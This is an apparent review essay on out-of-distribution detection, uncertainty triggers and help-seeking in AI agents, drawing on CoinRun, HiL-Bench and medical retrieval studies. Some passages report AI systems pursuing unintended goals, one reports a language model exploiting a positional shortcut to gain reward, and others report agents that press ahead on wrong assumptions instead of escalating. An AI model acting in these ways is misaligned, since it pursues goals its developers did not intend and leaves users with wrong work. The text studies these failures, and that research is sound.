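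The scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. New photographs of animals and vehicles scored 3.46, and house numbers scored 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher probability to handwritten digits, and two other types of density model had the same problem. The effect didn't occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the animals and vehicles.

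Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed one explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. If a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads. An input can likewise be too probable to be typical. Their test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the usual range for familiar data, and it detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases.

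Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath rejected this explanation in 2021 and blamed errors in the models' estimates. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews the dispute, along with a third proposal that the scores mostly reflect low-level features shared across datasets. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the foreign images are simpler than the familiar ones, which may be why it does not occur when the two datasets are swapped.

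Later methods correct for an image's complexity, compare the likelihoods from two models, or check how much the likelihood varies across several. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these methods still reduce each input to one number or a few. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which builds on the work of Zhang and her co-authors, explains that a single number can't be enough because, if many different inputs share a score, some unfamiliar distributions will always produce exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar one. A detector that measured only brightness could not tell a set of cat photographs from a set of equally bright car photographs.

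### Feature distance and disagreement between models

Another common detector uses the features that a trained classifier computes just before it gives an answer. It measures the *Mahalanobis distance* from the input to the nearest class:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the input's features, μ_c is the average features for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Dividing by this variation means a difference counts for less if familiar inputs often differ in the same way.

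Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance would identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave the two similar features.

They also trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from foreign features, using examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the most difficult datasets. When they restricted the distance to the most useful features for a particular foreign dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped most with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer would need to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

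*Ensemble disagreement* requires several models, usually with different random starting points. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar inputs but constrains them less elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of novelty. Training and running several models takes more compute than using one, and they can still agree on an unfamiliar input. If all of them learned to recognise cats by their pointed ears, they may all call a fox a cat. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles don't solve the underlying problem, because uncertainty about which familiar label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar.

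### Limits that apply to every detector

Better features might improve any of these detectors. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask what would remain impossible even with unlimited training data. They call detection learnable if a single method's error approaches the best achievable error as it gets more familiar examples, for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

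Detection is not learnable in general when familiar and foreign inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of the familiar inputs and 10% of the foreign ones look exactly alike. A detector can either accept these inputs or flag them.

| Share of inputs that are foreign | Error from accepting the ambiguous inputs | Error from flagging them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

The right choice depends on how common foreign inputs are, and familiar examples contain no information about that. The theorem applies where some detector could handle all the familiar inputs without error and some detector, not necessarily the same one, could flag all the foreign inputs. If the designer knows how common foreign inputs will be, a method may still approach the lowest achievable error, but that error stays above zero because familiar and foreign inputs overlap.

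Removing the overlap isn't enough if the foreign inputs are otherwise unrestricted. Any useful detector has to accept some inputs it wasn't trained on, and the foreign inputs could be exactly those. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors with limited flexibility, including ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, as long as there are infinitely many possible inputs. *GradPCA* (2025) gives a related result, that every detector does no better than guessing on some foreign distribution.

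Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect one detector to work everywhere. Detection is possible under some conditions, they find, such as a finite number of possible inputs combined with a large enough network, or a clear gap between familiar and foreign inputs within a limited space. Their theory therefore offers more support for detecting house numbers among animal photographs than for detecting an unfamiliar animal among other animals.

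### When detection is learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that some of the negative results depend on a strict definition of success. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if a designer can work out in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the method is guaranteed to reach that accuracy eventually, but the number of examples depends on the distribution of familiar inputs, which is unknown.

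| What the designer can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the probability of one kind changes smoothly from each input to its neighbours | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
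| They don't overlap, and anything between two familiar inputs is also familiar | No, with two or more dimensions | No, with two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar inputs don't concentrate on the region's edge or at single points | Yes | No, with two or more dimensions |

The method for the second row assumes that every foreign input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts any input that falls inside a ball. It therefore never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region. But familiar inputs might come from any number of widely scattered clusters, in which case no one can know in advance how many examples will cover them.

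With only the assumption in the first row, a detector could rule out every miss only by accepting nothing but exact copies of its training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method avoids this problem, however flexible. When half of all inputs are foreign, every method has cases in which its expected error is at least 25%. The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a family of detectors simple enough for ordinary learning would be simple enough for detection. The counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. These detectors are very simple, but familiar examples don't show which number is the exception.

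These are worst-case results, and detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have convenient properties, such as a gap. But a designer who relies on such a property is assuming that it will hold in situations the system hasn't yet encountered.

### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes the goal of a learner that never makes a mistake without warning. For each input, a "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer. The probability that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must stay below a chosen limit, and the total number of times it outputs "I don't know" must also be bounded. The guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, so new inputs don't have to resemble old ones.

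The simplest such learner starts with a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is true, and receives answers without noise. It gives an answer only if all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out agree.

Li, Littman and Walsh use the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. If the patrons are Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses about who plays the two roles. In this version, Ann is the instigator and Bob is the peacemaker.

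| Instigator | Peacemaker | Night 1: Ann and Bob | Night 2: Ann alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | No fight | Fight |
| Ann | Cal | Fight | Already ruled out |
| Bob | Ann | No fight | No fight |
| Bob | Cal | Fight | Already ruled out |
| Cal | Ann | No fight | No fight |
| Cal | Bob | No fight | No fight |

On night 1 the hypotheses make different predictions, so the learner outputs "I don't know". No fight breaks out, which rules out two of them. On night 2 the remaining four make different predictions, so the learner outputs "I don't know" again. A fight breaks out, which leaves only the true hypothesis, so the learner can answer every time from then on.

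Each "I don't know" removes at least one false hypothesis, because the hypotheses disagreed and can't all have been right. The true hypothesis is never removed, so the learner can output "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, which is five times here. With ten patrons the limit is 89, whereas a learner that memorised the result for each group of patrons could output it 1,024 times.

The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis isn't in the set. Suppose Ann fights only when she comes in alone. The first two nights would go as before and leave the same single hypothesis. When Ann comes in with Cal, the learner predicts a fight and is wrong. It will keep making this mistake, because it receives correct answers only after outputting "I don't know", which it no longer does.

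The pedestrian in Paris has the same problem if all their hypotheses imply looking right. If they also considered the hypothesis that the direction depends on the country, it would conflict with the others at the first French kerb and trigger deliberation.

Avoiding silent errors can also require many questions. Some rules say that an answer is "yes" only if certain features are all present. With n features, a learner that may guess can find such a rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2 to the power n/2. Noise also increases the number of these admissions. For estimating a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1, with 95% reliability, the standard bound is about 185. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make a few mistakes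 in exchange for fewer admissions.

### An imitator that defers when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent has many models of how the demonstrator might behave, and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's past actions. It considers only the models with enough weight and, for each possible action, finds the lowest probability that any of them gives.

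Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability either model gives it, so it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1, and lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability of 0.3. The probability of deferring ranges from 0 when the models agree completely to 1 when they are certain of different actions.

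Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent defers to the demonstrator less and less often, and that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs doesn't require the environment to reset after a mistake. But it assumes that one of the agent's models describes the demonstrator exactly, and that the designer sets the cut-off for taking a model seriously well below that model's initial weight. The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption is often unrealistic.

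In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models and ran for 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

The theorem guarantees much less. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking, and if all the models start with equal weight, the bound in this example is about 10⁵⁰. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length even without the theorem, so the good result is due to the particular example.

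### A learner that asks when it is far from past cases

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use distance rather than disagreement to detect novelty. At each step, their agent can act on its own or ask a mentor and take the mentor's action. Because some mistakes are irreparable, it aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole run. If every decision carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one and less than a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

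Any agent that asks a mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments, even though the mentor would never cause one there. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. The agent can't ask about every section, so it has to guess in the rest.

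The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. The other is *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe in this one:

loss in safety ≤ L × distance between the situations

L is a fixed constant. The agent tracks which policies match the mentor's answers and uses them to propose an action. It then finds the nearest recorded case in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if that case is too far away. It also occasionally asks at random. Under these assumptions, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero over a long enough run.

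That run may have to be extremely long. Cutting the guaranteed rate of asking for help by a factor of ten takes about a million times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and about 10⁴² times as many if ten numbers do, ignoring terms that grow more slowly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment and which must also earn a high reward.

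Local generalization depends on how the agent measures distance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that an out-of-distribution detector's score could serve as this measure, but the guarantee would then hold only if the score reflected the differences that affect safety. If the measure left out the direction of traffic, a kerb in Paris would be close to thousands of British kerbs where looking right was safe, and the agent would have no reason to ask for help.

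## Why a capable policy with the wrong goal may show no doubt

The pedestrian in Paris has the right goal, crossing safely, but the wrong habit for achieving it. A trained AI agent can have a deeper problem, where its skills still work in the new situation but serve a goal its designers never intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

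### Goal misgeneralization and loss of competence

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent still acts capably after a distribution shift but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that had lost its competence would run into enemies or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one can cause.

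The reward in CoinRun was correct, giving the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. But the coin was always at the right during training, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the agent apparently learned whichever was easier. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward did not specify which.

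Both kinds of failure produce a low score, so Langosco and colleagues used the agent's route to estimate whether it was pursuing some goal or following a pattern of moves that served none. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new square, the probability was about 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

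### Confidence in an action and doubt about a goal

An agent's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns each image of the game into a probability for every available action. A high probability means that training strongly favoured that action in similar situations. It doesn't indicate whether the designers intended a different goal.

Suppose the agent reaches a ledge with the coin on it. An agent pursuing the coin would jump over it with a probability of only 0.05, while one heading right would do so with a probability of 0.95. If an agent gave each goal a weight of one half, its policy would be

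P(jump) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5

A policy that gave two goals equal weight would be unsure how to act wherever they favoured different actions. Its confidence there would fall to 0.5, and a trigger for deliberation with a threshold of 0.8 would fire. Its confidence would stay high in the training levels, where both goals favoured the same actions.

But training gives an agent no reward for representing both goals. If the agent puts all the weight on "go right", it jumps with probability 0.95 and the trigger doesn't fire. There is no conflict or impasse either.

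### The CoinRun help experiment

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent would ask for help at the right moments. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then ran it on levels with the coin in random places. At any step, it could hand the decision to an expert, a second agent trained on the new kind of level. They ran each method on 1,000 seeds, the numbers the game uses to generate levels.

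Five of the triggers measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. They used the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action the agent chose, the network's raw scores for those two actions, and the entropy, or spread, of all the action probabilities. The researchers set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, one threshold was the confidence value that the agent had fallen below on 20% of training steps.

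In the new levels, that threshold triggered a request on very close to 20% of steps, and other thresholds behaved the same way. By these measures, the agent had low confidence about as often overall as it did in training, even though the coin was in the wrong place and the agent's goal was now wrong.

All five measures still beat no help, even when requests were rare, and they did about equally well. But most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. In training, the level had always ended there, so the agent had probably never learned what to do next. It rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, even though the coin's position was what had changed from training.

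Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to fit the training observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores new ones by their distance from the centre. A detector using raw images barely beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. One using the agent's internal features did better, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the misplaced coin.

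An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did clearly better than agents using any of the five uncertainty measures and about as well as those using the novelty detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many of them came early in the level, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. A signal that triggers a request only after the mistake can therefore be worse than asking at random or on a fixed schedule, both of which ignore the situation.

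### What the agent's features leave out

Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies directly on the new levels to find out how much better a trigger could be. At each step, a help policy chose whether the agent or the expert would act. This isn't a practical solution, since designers don't usually have the new situations in advance. Both help policies did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

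| What the help policy used | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given raw images had learned to hand control to the expert when the coin appeared, while the one given internal features did so near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so letting the expert handle the jump worked very well even if the policy didn't detect the coin.

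Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't encode the coin. The agent never had to notice the coin during training, because running right was enough. If this inference is correct, no trigger that relies only on those features can respond to a misplaced coin, whatever threshold it uses. Measuring distance with these features would also undermine the guarantees for agents that ask for help when they are far from past cases.

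The evidence for this is indirect. Asking for help near ledges worked so well that the help policy may have had little to gain from using the coin, even if the features did encode it. Langosco and colleagues provide some support from a similar agent, whose critic (the component that estimates future reward) gave about the same value whether or not a coin was visible. But when they mapped which pixels influenced that estimate at the end of a level, the map highlighted the wall "at least as much as the coin", so the network may still have encoded some information about the coin. Training a small classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

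### YRC-Bench

Random requests might do well in CoinRun because of how that game's levels are laid out. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using YRC-Bench, a benchmark for learning to yield and request control. It covered 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies.

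Each step the expert takes reduces the agent's reward by a set fraction of the average reward per step. If that fraction is 1, an agent that always defers to the expert earns about zero overall. Danesh and colleagues tested a range of fractions and combined the results, so a method couldn't rank first just by suiting one size of penalty.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because the agent has no access to the expert or the new tasks during training. To choose one, the researchers ran a rehearsal in which the trained agent acted as the expert.

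| Role | After deployment | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The trained agent | A weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks |
| Expert | An expert at the new tasks | The trained agent |
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |

The designer then deploys the agent with the threshold that worked best in the rehearsal. To make the weaker agent realistically bad, the designer needs a rough idea of how poorly the trained agent will do on the new tasks.

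Methods that used this rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weaker agent, so rehearsal may work less well in general. No single method came first in more than three environments, and again, asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence measures did better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

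These methods also performed much worse than help policies trained on the new tasks, and better thresholds would not close the gap. Choosing perfectly among the methods' candidate policies made little difference in most environments, whereas replacing the candidates with policies trained on the new tasks brought substantial gains in 10 environments. A rule that compares one number with a threshold seems too simple for many of these problems.

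These results concern help-seeking in general more than wrong goals; in the CoinRun example, the new levels differed in difficulty. The rehearsal is also particularly weak when the goal is wrong. If the trained agent runs right and ignores coins, the "expert" in the rehearsal does too, so the rehearsal can't show that asking for help at a coin would be worthwhile.

### Keeping several goals open

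One response is to make the system learn several goals that fit the training data, and to escalate when those goals lead to different actions. Ordinary ensembles aren't enough, because their members often learn the same rule.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that makes the models differ. In its example, a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis gives one network several output layers, called heads. Every head must label the training images correctly, but training also pushes the heads' answers on a set of new, unlabelled images towards statistical independence. One head may then respond to the animal and another to the background, and they will disagree about a cow in the desert. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could give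 the opposite of another's answer while relying on the same feature.

A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, using a training set in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models.

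The method needs unlabelled examples in which the two features predict different labels. For CoinRun, that would mean images with the coin away from its usual place, so the designer must already have a sample of the new situations. The method also works best if the features are unrelated in that sample, in which case the heads typically disagree on about half of it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this second condition. Its method trains the heads to disagree confidently only on the examples where they already disagree most, and the designer has to supply only a minimum for how often the features predict different labels. When they did so in 10% of new examples, a version with a minimum of 10% beat DivDis, but a version that assumed 50% did poorly.

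Daniels and colleagues also tried their method on a problem that is closer to learning a wrong goal. A network learns from cases where sensors correctly report whether a diamond is still in a vault, then must detect when someone has tampered with the sensors. "The diamond is there" and "the sensors report a diamond" fit the training cases equally well. The method's AUROC was within about one percentage point of the best specialised detector's, although the method had less information about the sensors.

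These tests used classifiers, and an agent that must act many times in a row is a harder case. DivDis also uses disagreement to choose a head, whereas a trigger would have to keep the heads and check them at every decision. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree about irrelevant features. In a trigger, that would cause false alarms, and there might still be no head that had learned the intended goal.

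### More varied training and richer features

Designers can also try to prevent the wrong goal from forming. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. The required share varies between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse reliably learned to seek the cheese only when it was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a version where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

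Rare exceptions have little effect because training rewards average performance. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels and worth 1 point, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore select training levels by regret:

regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent obtained

On a level where the mouse ignores reachable cheese, regret is close to 1, so training returns to that level more often. An agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret provably does nearly as well as possible on any mix of these levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods tested worked when 1% of levels were exceptional, and some worked with fewer. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training because it relied on poor estimates of the best achievable reward.

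This approach works only if training can include levels where the goals differ and the reward in those levels is correct. When no such levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest asking for help instead.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone can't separate some goals. The proof concerns an AI system that answers questions about the world, including some that its developers can't check. The system could learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators are always right during training, both goals produce the same answers, so their feedback can't guarantee that the system learns the honest goal. The theorem leaves open how often training would produce an honest system anyway, and whether examining the system's internals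 could help.

Trinh and colleagues recommend richer representations that encode the coin even when it has no immediate effect on reward. YRC-Bench gives some evidence that agents discard useful information. Help policies trained on the new tasks did better with raw observations than with the agent's internal signals alone in 15 of 19 environments. But Deep SVDD also had the raw CoinRun images and gained little from them. Encoding the coin makes a good trigger possible, but the trigger must still learn that the coin matters more than a new background.

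### Language-model agents that don't ask

Language models encode far more about the world than the CoinRun agent does, yet they can learn a wrong goal in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was correct, but the model learned to choose by position. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that reliably solved grid puzzles was still drawn to objects such as keys when they had no use, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

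*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten older language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ask for clarification when a question leaves the user's goal unclear. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for different films. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models correctly said they were, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when asked to answer them, the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. They also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% overstates how well they can tell the difference. Still, these models had some of the relevant information and rarely acted on it, whereas the CoinRun agent may not have had it at all.

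Agents that work on longer tasks show both patterns. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could get these details by asking a simulated person. The table shows the results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about |
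|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask for help. An agent that misses a single detail fails the whole task, so these scores make the models look worse at seeking help than the last column does. The GPT models mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions without noticing that anything was missing, much like the CoinRun agent. Claude more often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but still submitted an answer.

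Other tests also found large differences between models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that language models are poorly calibrated and inconsistent about when to hand a decision to a person. *LHAW* (2026), which also used tasks with missing details, found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, while Gemini models tended to ask for too little.

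Training can improve this. In the HiL-Bench study, a 32-billion-parameter model earned a reward for each question about a missing detail and a small penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. It became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so what the model learned was not specific to one field. But the researchers had planted the gaps in both fields in the same way, and knew which questions to reward. To reward the CoinRun agent for asking about the coin's position, someone would first have had to realise that the coin might move.

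## How confidence signals behave under distribution shift

After a distribution shift, a default's confidence can help a trigger in two ways. Its average may fall as mistakes become more common, so more decisions drop below a fixed threshold. It may also keep its sensitivity, so the trigger still picks out the decisions that most need help. Either is useful without the other. For example, if confidence fell from 95% to 60% on every answer, its AUROC would be 0.5, but a trigger with an 80% threshold would escalate everything, which is sensible when most answers are wrong.

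Much of the current work on confidence under distribution shift goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) by Xie, Tang and colleagues cites it for the finding that rescaling a model's confidence after training works badly under distribution shift. Engineers fit the rescaling to familiar examples, so it corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on those examples, which may differ from the gap on unfamiliar ones.

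### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A model's stated confidence sometimes hardly changes under distribution shift. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, rewarding it for right answers, and had it state its confidence in each answer. It was right 83% of the time on new maths problems and 5% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The calibration errors they report imply an average confidence of about 99% on both. A trigger that starts deliberation when confidence falls below 0.8 would almost never have fired, even on SimpleQA.

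A second version of the model also earned rewards for accurate confidence. Its average confidence fell from about 82% on the maths problems to at most 45% on SimpleQA, though 45% is still far above the 5% of answers that were right.

Even without such training, a model's confidence can fall more on the questions it gets wrong. *Caliper* (2026) altered questions about cause and effect that five models had answered correctly. It reports that on one type of question, confidence fell two to five times further where the change made a model go wrong than where the model stayed right. In the clearest case, the drops were 0.135 and 0.025.

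### Looking up medical literature only when unsure

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested a retrieval trigger that many AI products could use. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, first answers a multiple-choice medical question from memory. The system then calculates the margin between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. If the margin is above a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, it retrieves the five most relevant of 10,000 medical documents and the model answers again.

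The researchers used 500 questions from each of three tests. MedQA consists of US licensing exam questions, MMLU-Pro covers broader health and biology, and MedXpertQA is for specialists.

| Test | Right from memory | Right with constant lookup | Change | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

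The last column is labeled calibration, but it reports AUROC, which measures sensitivity, or how well the margin separates right answers from wrong ones. The margin separated them well on the two tests where lookup made little difference, and not at all on the one where lookup helped most. On the specialist questions, the best threshold sent every question to lookup.

Other signals did no better than the margin. On a subset of 200 specialist questions, the researchers compared the margin with the probability of the chosen answer, the spread of all the probabilities, the agreement between five sampled answers and the model's own rating of its certainty. The AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. Agreement failed because the model often gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. Rules that used these signals to decide when to look something up reached 17.5% to 19.0% accuracy, compared with 19.4%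 for looking up at random and 27.0% for always looking up.

Random lookup beat the best confidence rule by less than one question in 200, and may have done so only because it looked things up more often. Constant lookup's lead is much more reliable, and its accuracy was close to the most any trigger could achieve. In the full set of 500 questions, lookup corrected 66 answers and spoiled 13, so a perfect trigger that looked up only those 66 would have been right about 28% of the time, against 26% for constant lookup. Skipping lookup on these specialist questions therefore lost much more accuracy than a better trigger could have gained over constant lookup.

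### Recognising a new domain without recognising the errors

She and her colleagues then tried five ways of correcting the margin. One reversed it, in case high confidence had become a sign of error. Another used only the order of the scores. The best correction raised the AUROC on the specialist questions from 0.506 to 0.507.

One of the corrections relied on a separate program trained to distinguish specialist questions from licensing exam questions. She and her colleagues report that the program detected the shift but rated all the specialist questions about equally unfamiliar, so it couldn't indicate which ones the model would get wrong.

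This is still useful because a trigger can apply one policy to a whole domain. Suppose half of a system's questions resemble MMLU-Pro and half resemble MedXpertQA. Based on the figures in the table, looking up every question would give the right answer 52.7% of the time. Looking up all the specialist questions and no others would raise that to 53.4% with half as many lookups, without using any information about individual errors. She and colleagues recommend a policy of this kind, using confidence to decide only in domains where someone has tested it. However, their program learned from examples of the specialist questions, so the result doesn't show that a system would detect a new domain unaided.

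### How far the medical result extends

The model's accuracy on the specialist questions was 14.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. If it had learned about 5% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, roughly two thirds of its right answers would have been luck. No confidence signal can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a signal that ranked every learned answer above every guess would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. Part of the drop from 0.781 would therefore occur in any model with accuracy this close to chance.

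She and her colleagues also tested five larger models, which scored well above chance on the specialist questions. These models stated their confidence in words, and each answered 200 questions per test.

| Model | Right, MedQA | Right, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.538 |
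| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.493 |

In three of the models, confidence was informative on the licensing exam and much less so on the specialist questions, which supports the original finding. The other two showed little sensitivity even on the exam. The MedQA figures are rough, since a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right makes only ten errors. She and colleagues also don't report how much lookup would have helped these models, so the evidence for the second half of their argument comes from Qwen2.5-32B.

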